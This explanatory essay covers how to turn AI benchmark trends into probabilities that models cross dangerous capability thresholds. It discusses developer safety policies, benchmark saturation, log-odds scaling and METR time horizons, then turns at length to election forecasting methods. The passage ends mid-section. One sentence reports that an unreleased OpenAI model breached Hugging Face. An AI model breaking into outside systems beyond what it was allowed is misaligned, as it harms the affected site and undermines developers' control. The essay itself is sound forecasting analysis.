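# Turning benchmark trends into probabilities of crossing dangerous capability thresholds

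## What is a capability threshold, and what must a forecast of crossing it say?

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which an AI developer or regulator says that a model needs stronger safeguards. Such abilities include helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, and doing AI research well enough to speed up AI progress itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies on these thresholds, defines them as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards.

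Safeguards take time to build, so it is important to know in advance how likely a model is to cross a capability threshold. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, delayed parts of the development and release of its model Astra for several weeks while it strengthened protections against hacking. An earlier warning would have given it more time for that work. The evidence for such a warning comes mostly from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run on different models to compare their scores, often the percentage of tasks solved. Turning a series of these scores into a probability takes several more steps, starting with defining the threshold.

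### Thresholds in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of danger, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, with no human help, working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers), from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise new attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI still used the 2025 wording on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical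 threshold.

One example from biology is the higher of the two weapons thresholds in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy, 3.4, as current on 2 December. The threshold concerns models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets that team develop such a weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, when the team would have needed one in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

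The same policy has a threshold for AI research, which can be met in two ways. The first is that Claude models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes, or expects, AI progress at double its earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible main cause. At that rate, two years' worth of progress happens in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, then a doubled year brings roughly an 81-fold gain. As Anthropic points out, this is much harder than making each researcher twice as productive.

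Anthropic's research threshold is more numerical than most. The nearest equivalent in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the framework gives no figure for "substantially". None of these thresholds contains a benchmark score, and the numbers that do appear describe the pace or cost of a company's research.

### Choosing a line on a benchmark

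Somebody therefore has to choose a score, the proxy line, to stand for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Developers partly do this themselves. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that it fixes in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Google sets "alert thresholds", which can draw on test results and expert opinion. It sets them low so that an alert comes before a model can reach the dangerous level between two rounds of testing, and it may move them if progress speeds up.

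Neither company relies on a fixed test score alone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the automated results together with expert testing and doubts about the tests themselves. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. A forecaster who wants a numerical forecast today therefore has to choose and defend a cutoff that the developer has not set.

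The frontier score is the best score any model has reached on the benchmark by a given date. The margin is the distance from the frontier score up to the proxy line, on a stated scale. The lead time is the time between the date a forecast is made and the date it is for. If the proxy line is 60% and the frontier score is 40%, a forecast made on 1 January for 30 June has a margin of 20 percentage points and a lead time of six months.

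The choice of benchmark can matter more than any later step in the forecast. Astra solved 100% of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark. Suppose one forecaster had chosen 90% on ExploitBench as the score that stands for the Critical threshold, and another had chosen 60% on ExploitGym. Given Astra's results, the first would have announced a crossing, while the second would have reported that the model was 17.6 points short of it.

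OpenAI did not rely on the perfect score either. It worried that Astra had met the ExploitBench problems in training, so it built a fresh set of 20 serious flaws, all of them disclosed recently, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It also had experts set the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where Astra found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. Only on all of this evidence together did OpenAI conclude that the model had crossed. (Whether reaching a proxy line makes a model dangerous is a separate question from whether a model will reach it.)

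### Why "20 points below the line" is not a forecast

To forecast when a model will cross a threshold, we need to know how fast scores are rising as well as how far below the threshold they are. OpenAI's own hacking scores show how fast they can rise. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). At that pace, about 16 points a month, a 20-point margin would close in a little over five weeks, whereas it would last four years on a benchmark where the frontier score rises five points a year.

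Two scores from one company are thin evidence for any rate. The calculation also assumes that every point is equally hard to gain, but the last tasks on a benchmark are often the hardest, and a 20-point rise from 76% means reaching 96%. A common remedy is to measure scores in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the score written as a fraction. This scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. On it, the rise from 27% to 76% is a distance of 2.15, and the rise from 76% to 96% is 2.03. The estimated time for the 20-point rise therefore grows from five weeks to nearly three months. Because changing the scale can change the estimate this much, a margin means little unless its scale is stated.

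Even a good estimate of speed gives only a crossing date, while a probability also requires a range of possible speeds and a lead time. Suppose that the margin is 20 points and that a forecaster considers every steady pace between 5 and 20 points a month equally likely. To cross within two months, the frontier score must gain at least 10 points a month. Two thirds of the range from 5 to 20 lies above 10, so the probability of crossing is 67%. For a lead time of one month it is practically zero, because only the fastest pace would be enough. For four months it is 100%, because even the slowest pace would be enough. The probability therefore depends on the lead time even when the margin stays the same. Similarly, a five-point lead in the polls is a much stronger sign of victory on the eve of an election than a year before it.

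Real forecasts need a better-supported spread of speeds than this one, and they must allow for progress that comes in jumps. But they use the same ingredients: a margin, a lead time, and a statement of how uncertain the pace is.

### The question in full

A forecast of crossing a capability threshold must specify the set of models, the exact threshold, the test conditions and the date. Without these details, no one could later judge whether an answer to "Will AI cross the cyber threshold soon?" was right. The events of 2026 show what goes wrong when a forecast omits one of them.

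A forecast must say which models it covers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra, then an internal model, had reached the Critical level. A forecast about all models, including internal ones, was close to coming true that day, while a forecast about public models could not come true until Astra's release at the earliest. The difference matters because a model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside has access to it. But outsiders seldom see internal scores, so a forecast that includes internal models is harder to make and to check.

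Anthropic's research threshold raises a similar difficulty, because predicting whether the company will determine that it has met the threshold means predicting the company's own forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and then, on 10 November, that it had met it. The determination rested on the models that Anthropic expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. In the safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic stated that this model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic only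 expects.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list updated thresholds for both AI research and new biological weapons. A question about "Anthropic's biological threshold" therefore needs to include the policy's version number. A proxy threshold set at a fixed score on a fixed benchmark avoids this problem, which is a large part of its appeal.

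Test conditions can change a score even when the underlying model stays the same. OpenAI aims to measure the most that a capable attacker could get out of a model. It tests with the strongest settings, a variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a given model. Its published hacking scores for Astra came from a special access level for security work, not the version ordinary customers get. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, so a benchmark run on the ordinary version would measure refusals as much as ability.

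A forecast must also specify a date and the event that has to happen by then. For example, someone might have forecast that an OpenAI model would reach the Critical cyber level by 31 August 2026. On 7 August the company could not rule this out, and on 1 September it announced that Astra met the threshold. The forecast missed by a day if the event was the company's announcement, but it was very probably right if the event was a model having the ability, because Astra is unlikely to have acquired it overnight.

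With these choices made, the question fits in one line. Let F(t) be the frontier score at time t among the chosen models under the chosen conditions, let L be the proxy line, let t₀ be today and let h be the lead time. The margin, in points, is L − F(t₀), and the forecast is

P( F(t₀ + h) ≥ L, given everything known at t₀ ).

F is the highest score so far, so once it reaches a threshold it cannot fall back below it. A complete question might be, "What is the probability that, by 30 June 2027, at least one publicly available model scores 60% or more on ExploitGym, with safety refusals switched off, one attempt per task and a stated spending limit?" People may still disagree about the probability, but in July 2027 they will be able to settle whether a model reached the threshold.

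### How to score the answer

A single probability forecast is nearly impossible to refute. If a forecaster gives a crossing a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sound, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Many forecasts are therefore needed to judge a forecaster or a method.

One test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Another test is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecaster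 was certain of the wrong answer every time.

Here is an invented forecaster with five questions, each about whether the frontier score on some benchmark would reach a line within six months.

| Benchmark | Stated probability | Line reached? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 70% | yes (1) | 0.09 |
| C | 60% | no (0) | 0.36 |
| D | 20% | no (0) | 0.04 |
| E | 10% | no (0) | 0.01 |

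The squared gaps add up to 0.51, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.102. Benchmark C accounts for about 70% of the total. Somebody who answers 50% to everything always has a gap of 0.5, which squares to 0.25, so their Brier score is always 0.25. Anyone who scores higher than 0.25 over a long run would have done better to answer 50% every time.

Squaring has a useful side effect, which is that it makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p, the score they should expect is

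q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Forecasters cannot control the last term. The term (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when they announce exactly what they believe. Exaggerating to sound decisive or hedging towards the middle therefore worsens their score on average.

But 0.25 is easy to beat. If frontier scores reach the line in only 10 of 100 cases, a forecaster who knows only this overall frequency can say 10% every time, be perfectly calibrated, and score 0.09. A low Brier score may therefore show only that the questions were easy, so a method has to beat the constant forecast on the same questions. Suppose 80 of 200 questions end in a crossing. A forecaster who says 40% every time is calibrated and scores 0.24. Another forecaster gives 10% to one group of 100 questions and 70% to the other 100, and the groups have 10 and 70 crossings respectively. This forecaster is also calibrated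 but scores 0.15, and the improvement comes entirely from distinguishing likely crossings from unlikely ones.

The thresholds themselves have been crossed too rarely to provide anything like 200 cases. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has announced two crossings. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, and it designated Astra as Critical in September. Two events are too few to establish calibration. Ordinary benchmarks provide far more questions, because a forecaster can choose many score cutoffs and many past dates. But one strong new model can raise the frontier score past dozens of cutoffs in the same week, and dozens of questions settled by one release provide much less evidence of calibration than dozens of independent ones.

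## How have benchmark scores risen in the past?

Past benchmark scores are the main evidence for how a frontier score is likely to change. The largest study of them, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), predates ChatGPT. It covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using results from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published scores.

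Most of these benchmarks had too little history to be useful, and only about half had results from three or more dates. The researchers therefore kept only the records with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. They then grouped the curves by shape using a self-organising map, a type of neural network. The largest group, with 460 curves (43%), rose fairly steadily. Another 378 (35%) came close to their final level early and then barely moved. The remaining 241 (22%) stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply.

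These bursts matter most for early warning, because a forecaster who extended the flat part of such a curve would have given a crossing almost no chance shortly before it happened. But 22% is not the probability that a flat benchmark will take off, because a benchmark that was still flat when the data ended in 2022 counted as a plateau, even if a burst came a year later.

It is also impossible to tell from a plateau alone why scores stopped rising. Ott and colleagues point out that the technology may be stuck, researchers may have lost interest, or the benchmark may have no room left for higher scores. Only the last rules out a later burst. The percentages also come from a time when many researchers built models for one task. Today a single general model can set records on many benchmarks at once, so the three shapes are a better guide to the present than how often each occurred.

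### How quickly benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks for language models. Most of the benchmarks came from developers' own reports and widely cited papers.

They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio. It is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative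 to its standard error.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on how the noise is calculated. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For example, if the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88% on a benchmark with 400 questions, the noise is calculated as if there were only 20. The standard error is then 9.5 points and the index is 0.84, which counts as highly saturated. With all 400 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points and the index is 0.03. When the researchers reran their analysis with the full question counts, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than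 the count of saturated benchmarks.

The index also uses the best observed score to estimate the ceiling. A benchmark with five models bunched at 30% would therefore count as saturated, although a better model could still score much higher.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose only modestly with age. Of those released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the upward trend was not statistically significant. The figure for the newer benchmarks fits a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

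Akhtar and colleagues also tested which design choices keep a benchmark useful for longer. Benchmarks with open-ended questions didn't stay useful for longer than multiple-choice ones. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be conclusive. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. So did those with more questions, although part of that advantage arises because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. A forecaster choosing a benchmark for a proxy line would still do well to pick a large one written by experts.

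### Why steady progress looks like an S

A score capped at 100% cannot rise at the same rate forever. If OpenAI's hacking scores had kept rising at their autumn 2025 pace, they would have passed 100% within two months.

Benchmarks usually mix easy, medium and hard tasks, with most of medium difficulty. A weak model solves only the easy ones. As models improve, the score climbs quickly when they begin to solve the medium tasks, then slows when only the hardest remain, producing an S-shaped curve. If the curve has the standard "logistic" form, it becomes a straight line on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the score as a fraction. The table shows how the score changes with each one-unit rise in log-odds.

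| Log-odds | Score | Points gained in this step |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |

The same amount of progress raises the score by 23 points in the middle of the range and by 7 near either end. A small step on the log-odds scale changes a score p by p(1−p) times the size of the step. That factor is 0.25 at a score of 50% and less than 0.05 at 95%.

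In log-odds, 60% is 0.41, 80% is 1.39 and 95% is 2.94. The rise from 60% to 80% is therefore 0.98, and the rise from 80% to 95% is 1.56, even though it is five percentage points smaller. If the frontier score took six months to rise from 60% to 80%, it would take another nine and a half months to reach 95% at the same rate in log-odds.

Using a logistic curve assumes a particular spread of difficulty across the tasks, and some benchmarks don't fit that assumption. If a third of the tasks require the same skill, and no model has it yet, the score will stall at about two thirds and then jump once a model acquires the skill. This can produce bursts like those Ott and colleagues found, and no change of scale would have predicted their timing.

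### Ceilings below 100%

The log-odds scale also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If the official answer key has errors, a model that answers every question correctly will score below 100%.

Faults in benchmarks are common. Akhtar and colleagues found that 40 of their 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, which include wrong answer keys, leaked questions and unstable test conditions. They cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, had tests that reject working solutions. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Epoch AI had graded one newly reviewed benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked the information to judge four others.

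Suppose that 6% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, so that the ceiling c is 94%. The corrected scale is ln(p/(c−p)), which measures the score against what is achievable. On the ordinary log-odds scale, going from 90% to 92% is a step of 0.25. On the corrected scale it is 0.71, almost three times as far, because only four achievable points were left and the step uses up two of them. (Multiple-choice tests need a similar correction at the bottom. With four options, random guessing already scores 25%.)

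A proxy line at 95% on this benchmark lies above the ceiling, and no amount of progress will get an honest model there. Usually nobody knows the exact ceiling, so the doubt about it has to enter the forecast. If a forecaster sees a 30% chance that the ceiling is below 95%, the probability of an honest crossing cannot exceed 70%, however long the lead time. (A model that has memorised the faulty answers can still score above the ceiling, in which case the crossing says little about its ability.)

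### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models approach the maximum score on individual benchmarks so quickly that researchers have tried to build scales with no maximum. One such scale, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method behind it. The method is similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams.

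The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. In the version that Epoch AI describes, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

In log-odds, this is α(C − D). The log-odds therefore rise linearly with the model's capability, C, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, D, should score 50%. The ECI is in effect the log-odds scale, adjusted to work across different benchmarks.

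Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to join the benchmarks. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one, or about +2 and −2 in log-odds. The new benchmark is therefore 4/0.1 = 40 points more difficult. If model B scores 50% on the new benchmark, it is 20 points more capable than A. The old benchmark alone would measure this gap poorly, since B would score about 98% on it, leaving only two percentage points for any stronger model. With enough overlaps, a chain of benchmarks can link models that no single benchmark could compare.

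Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Only the differences between models are meaningful, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The slope determines how quickly scores on a benchmark rise as ECI increases. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4. But WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

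Epoch AI estimates that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the score would rise by 35 points in two and a half years and by 13 points in eleven months.

As for the latest level, Mantell and Stewart gave both Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 on 23 October 2026, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, was at about 167 for that date. By November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

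A general index can hide differences that matter for a particular danger. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI also publishes a cybersecurity version, which is a more natural scale for a hacking threshold than the general index.

### METR's time horizon

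*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of AI ability used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times those who succeed. Then it runs a model on the same tasks, six times each in the procedure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and p the model's chance of success, the curve is

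ln(p/(1−p)) = a − b·log₂(t).

The number a reflects the model's ability, and b is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(a/b). If a is 6, b is 1 and t is in minutes, the time horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The model would succeed on a two-hour task a little over a quarter of the time, and its 80% time horizon, found the same way, would be about 24 minutes.

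A time horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that the agents complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have a 50% chance on every task as long as its time horizon. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

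The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, equivalent to a tenfold rise in a year, whereas the original paper had found about seven months for the period since 2019. Margins are naturally stated in doublings here. For example, a proxy line at 108 hours would be two doublings above the frontier, or a little over seven months away if the pace held.

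The two indices show roughly the same recent rate of progress. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months.

But equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty grows with the time a task takes people. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly grew. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside this flat stretch the relationship was close to a straight line, which supports forecasts at today's level. But there could be a similar flat stretch among tasks that take people weeks,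 where there is little data, and time horizons would rise quickly across it.

### What a forecasting model has to reproduce

A model of these histories has to keep scores within their bounds. It does this automatically if it uses log-odds, with a corrected ceiling where there is evidence of faulty questions. The ECI and the number of time-horizon doublings have no upper bound.

A forecast must also never show the frontier score falling, because that score is the highest reached so far. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Both scored slightly below the record that Claude Fable 5 had set in June, so the record didn't change. Election forecasts differ in this respect, since a candidate can lose a lead. The exception is a scale like the ECI, where new data can change old scores. For example, Lee's analysis put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and by late October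 its score was 166.

Records also move in jumps, because a frontier score can only change when somebody tests a new model or finds a better way to run an old one. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the ECI record rose by only 0.3 points in almost a year. Between September 2024 and June 2026 it rose twelve times, by 0.3 to 6 points each time and 2.2 on average. By Epoch AI's dates, 47% of the 30-day periods that began within that stretch contained no new record, though a smooth trend line would show a gain of more than a point in every period. A forecast one month ahead therefore depends heavily on whether a major release is due, while over a year the jumps largely average out.

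Finally, a benchmark can stop measuring progress while models keep improving. METR (2026) noted in February that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the last model on its chart was Claude Mythos Preview, added that month. If someone had asked that spring whether METR would reliably measure a 24-hour time horizon by the end of September, the existing tasks could not have produced a "yes", however capable the models were. Saturated benchmarks are similarly misleading, because their scores level off in a way that looks like a slowdown. A forecaster fitting a trend should drop those flat scores, or treat them only as evidence that the models were at least that good.

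## How do election models turn a lead into a probability of winning?

Election forecasters have long had to turn a measured gap and a date into a probability, which is what a benchmark forecaster wants to do. On 1 September 2020, The Economist's model predicted that Joe Biden would get 54% of the two-party vote (the votes for the two main candidates) in the US presidential election, and gave him an 87% chance of winning. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) shows how the predicted vote share leads to the chance of winning.

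US states choose the president through electoral votes, and almost every state gives all of its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. Gelman and colleagues assume that Biden needed 51.7% of the national two-party vote to win enough states. If the error in the predicted share follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

P(win) = Φ((predicted share − share needed) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. With σ at 2 points, Biden's cushion of 2.3 points is 1.15 standard deviations, and the probability is 87.5%. If the predicted share drops by half a point, the probability falls to 81.6%. If σ is 4 points instead of 2, it falls to 72%.

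Most of the difficulty lies in choosing σ. Gelman (2024), in *Polling averages and political forecasts*, separates three things: the polls today, the polls just before the election, and the result. Anyone who reads today's polling average as a forecast assumes that all three are equal. In fact opinion can move before election day, and the final polls can be wrong. (For a benchmark, the counterparts are unpredictable progress before the forecast date and error in today's measured margin.)

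### Polls, hidden opinion and a walk run backwards

The Economist's model builds on an earlier one by the political scientist Drew Linzer. In *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (2013), Linzer tested his model on the 2008 election between Barack Obama and John McCain, using 1,731 state polls.

The model first estimates underlying opinion in each state, treating each poll as a noisy sample of that opinion on one day. If support is really 50%, a poll of 600 people has a standard error of about 2 points, so two such polls can easily differ by 4 points even when nobody has changed their mind.

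Linzer puts that hidden opinion on the log-odds scale and splits it into a state part that changes slowly and a national part that shifts every state by the same amount, as a party convention might. The national part lets the model use polls from other states to estimate opinion in any one state. For example, pollsters surveyed Indiana only six times between May and August 2008, and the model filled the gaps with the pattern from the other 49 states.

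Both parts follow a random walk, in which each day's value is the neighbouring day's value plus a random step that averages zero. Some steps cancel out, so uncertainty grows with the square root of time. If a typical daily step is 0.2 points, the typical movement is 2 points over 100 days and 4 points over 400 days.

Unusually, the walk starts on election day and runs backwards. Forecasters can partly predict the result before they know how the campaign will unfold, because voters tend to punish the governing party when times are bad. Linzer took a prediction from a model with three inputs: economic growth in the second quarter, the president's approval rating in June, and whether the governing party had already held the White House for two terms or more. The model predicted that Obama would get 54.3% of the two-party vote, and he got 53.7%.

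Linzer turned this into a prediction for each state and used it as the prior, the model's estimate before any polls are included. The prior's standard deviation was 0.22 in log-odds, or about 5.6 points for a state near 50%. The walk connects the prior to the latest polls. Two months out, many random steps separate the last poll from the election, so the prior has a large influence on the forecast. That influence shrinks as the election approaches, and on the eve, with hardly any steps left, the forecast depends almost entirely on the polls.

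Linzer also fixes the national part at zero on election day, so the model predicts a recovery when a candidate is polling below the prior in most states at once. Obama was in that position two months before the election, and the model correctly projected that his support would rise.

Finally, the computer draws thousands of possible outcomes that fit both the polls and the prior, and adds up the electoral votes in each. The probability of winning is the share of these outcomes in which the candidate gets at least 270 of the 538 votes.

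The forecast intervals narrowed as the election approached. Two months out, the 90% interval for Obama's share in Florida was 3.5 points on either side of the estimate, and a month later it was 2.6. On election day it ran from 50.1% to 51.9%, and the result was 51.4%. Linzer also tried a cruder prior, each state's average vote over the previous four elections, which gave Obama an 87% chance of winning with two months left and over 99% on election day.

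The model predicted the wrong winner in only one state, Indiana, but its intervals were somewhat too narrow. The 90% intervals contained the result in 80% to 90% of states for most of the campaign and in fewer than 80% at the end. Linzer attributes this mainly to states with few polls, where errors were unlikely to average out.

### The same lead at different distances

A simplified version, without the prior, shows how the probability depends on the time left. Suppose that a candidate has 52% in the polls and needs 50%, that opinion moves by a typical 0.2 points a day, and that the final polling average has a typical error of 2 points. With h days left, the two sources of uncertainty combine as

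σ = √(0.2² × h + 2²).

| Days left | Typical movement still to come | σ | Chance of winning | Chance if the polls had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 2.0 | 84% | 100% |
| 25 | 1 point | 2.2 | 81% | 98% |
| 100 | 2 points | 2.8 | 76% | 84% |
| 225 | 3 points | 3.6 | 71% | 75% |

The same two-point lead gives a candidate a 71% chance of winning in the spring and an 84% chance on election morning. Polling error makes little difference early on, when a shift in the race is the larger risk. By the last day, polling error is the only risk left, and a forecaster who ignores it will give the leader a 100% chance of winning.

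### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging many polls removes almost all of the sampling error but none of the error that all the polls share. Suppose each poll has an independent error of 2 points and they all share another error of 2 points. A single poll is then typically off by 2.8 points, an average of 25 polls by 2.04, and an average of 100 by 2.01.

Polls can share an error when they oversample the same kinds of people. In 2016, polls in several midwestern states overstated Hillary Clinton's support by several points. Gelman and colleagues report that analysts attributed part of this error to samples with too many highly educated voters, which some pollsters had failed to correct.

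The Economist model explicitly allows for such errors. In *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) keep Linzer's backward walk and prior, but they let opinion move more similarly in similar states. They estimate how similar states are from past results and traits such as education. They adjust for each pollster's habits, for telephone or online interviewing, and for whether a poll covers likely voters or all adults. They then add a term for the error that remains, which is more strongly correlated between similar states.

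The correlation between states' polling errors can matter more than any single state's forecast. Suppose a trailing candidate can win only by taking three particular states, and has a 20% chance in each. If the polling errors are independent, the chance of taking all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the error is the same in all three states, an error large enough to flip one flips them all, so the chance is 20%.

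Shared error is difficult to measure because a gap between a poll and the result may also mean that voters changed their minds. Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, separate polling error from changes in opinion by modelling opinion as a random walk that is observed directly only on election day. They estimate that polls overstated Democratic support by about 2 points in both the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Across state contests as a whole, they found no systematic lean towards either party, so a forecaster cannot correct the polls by subtracting a fixed amount.

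Error terms widen a model's range of outcomes but don't fix bad polls. When Heidemanns and colleagues ran their model on the 2016 data, it still overrated Clinton in Michigan, but the wider range avoided the overconfidence that a simple polling average would have produced.

### The 2016 Princeton forecast

The neuroscientist Sam Wang ran a much simpler model at the Princeton Election Consortium, a forecasting website. Two days before the 2016 election, he explained in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016) why the site had been giving Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning.

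Wang combined the state polls into a single number, the Meta-Margin, which is how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to make the election a toss-up. It stood at 2.6 points in Clinton's favour. Finally, Wang assumed a typical size for the final error and calculated how often an error would wipe out the 2.6 points, using a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve but makes large errors more likely.

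The code assumed a typical error of less than one point. The table repeats the calculation for several values, and the last column shows the results for an ordinary bell curve.

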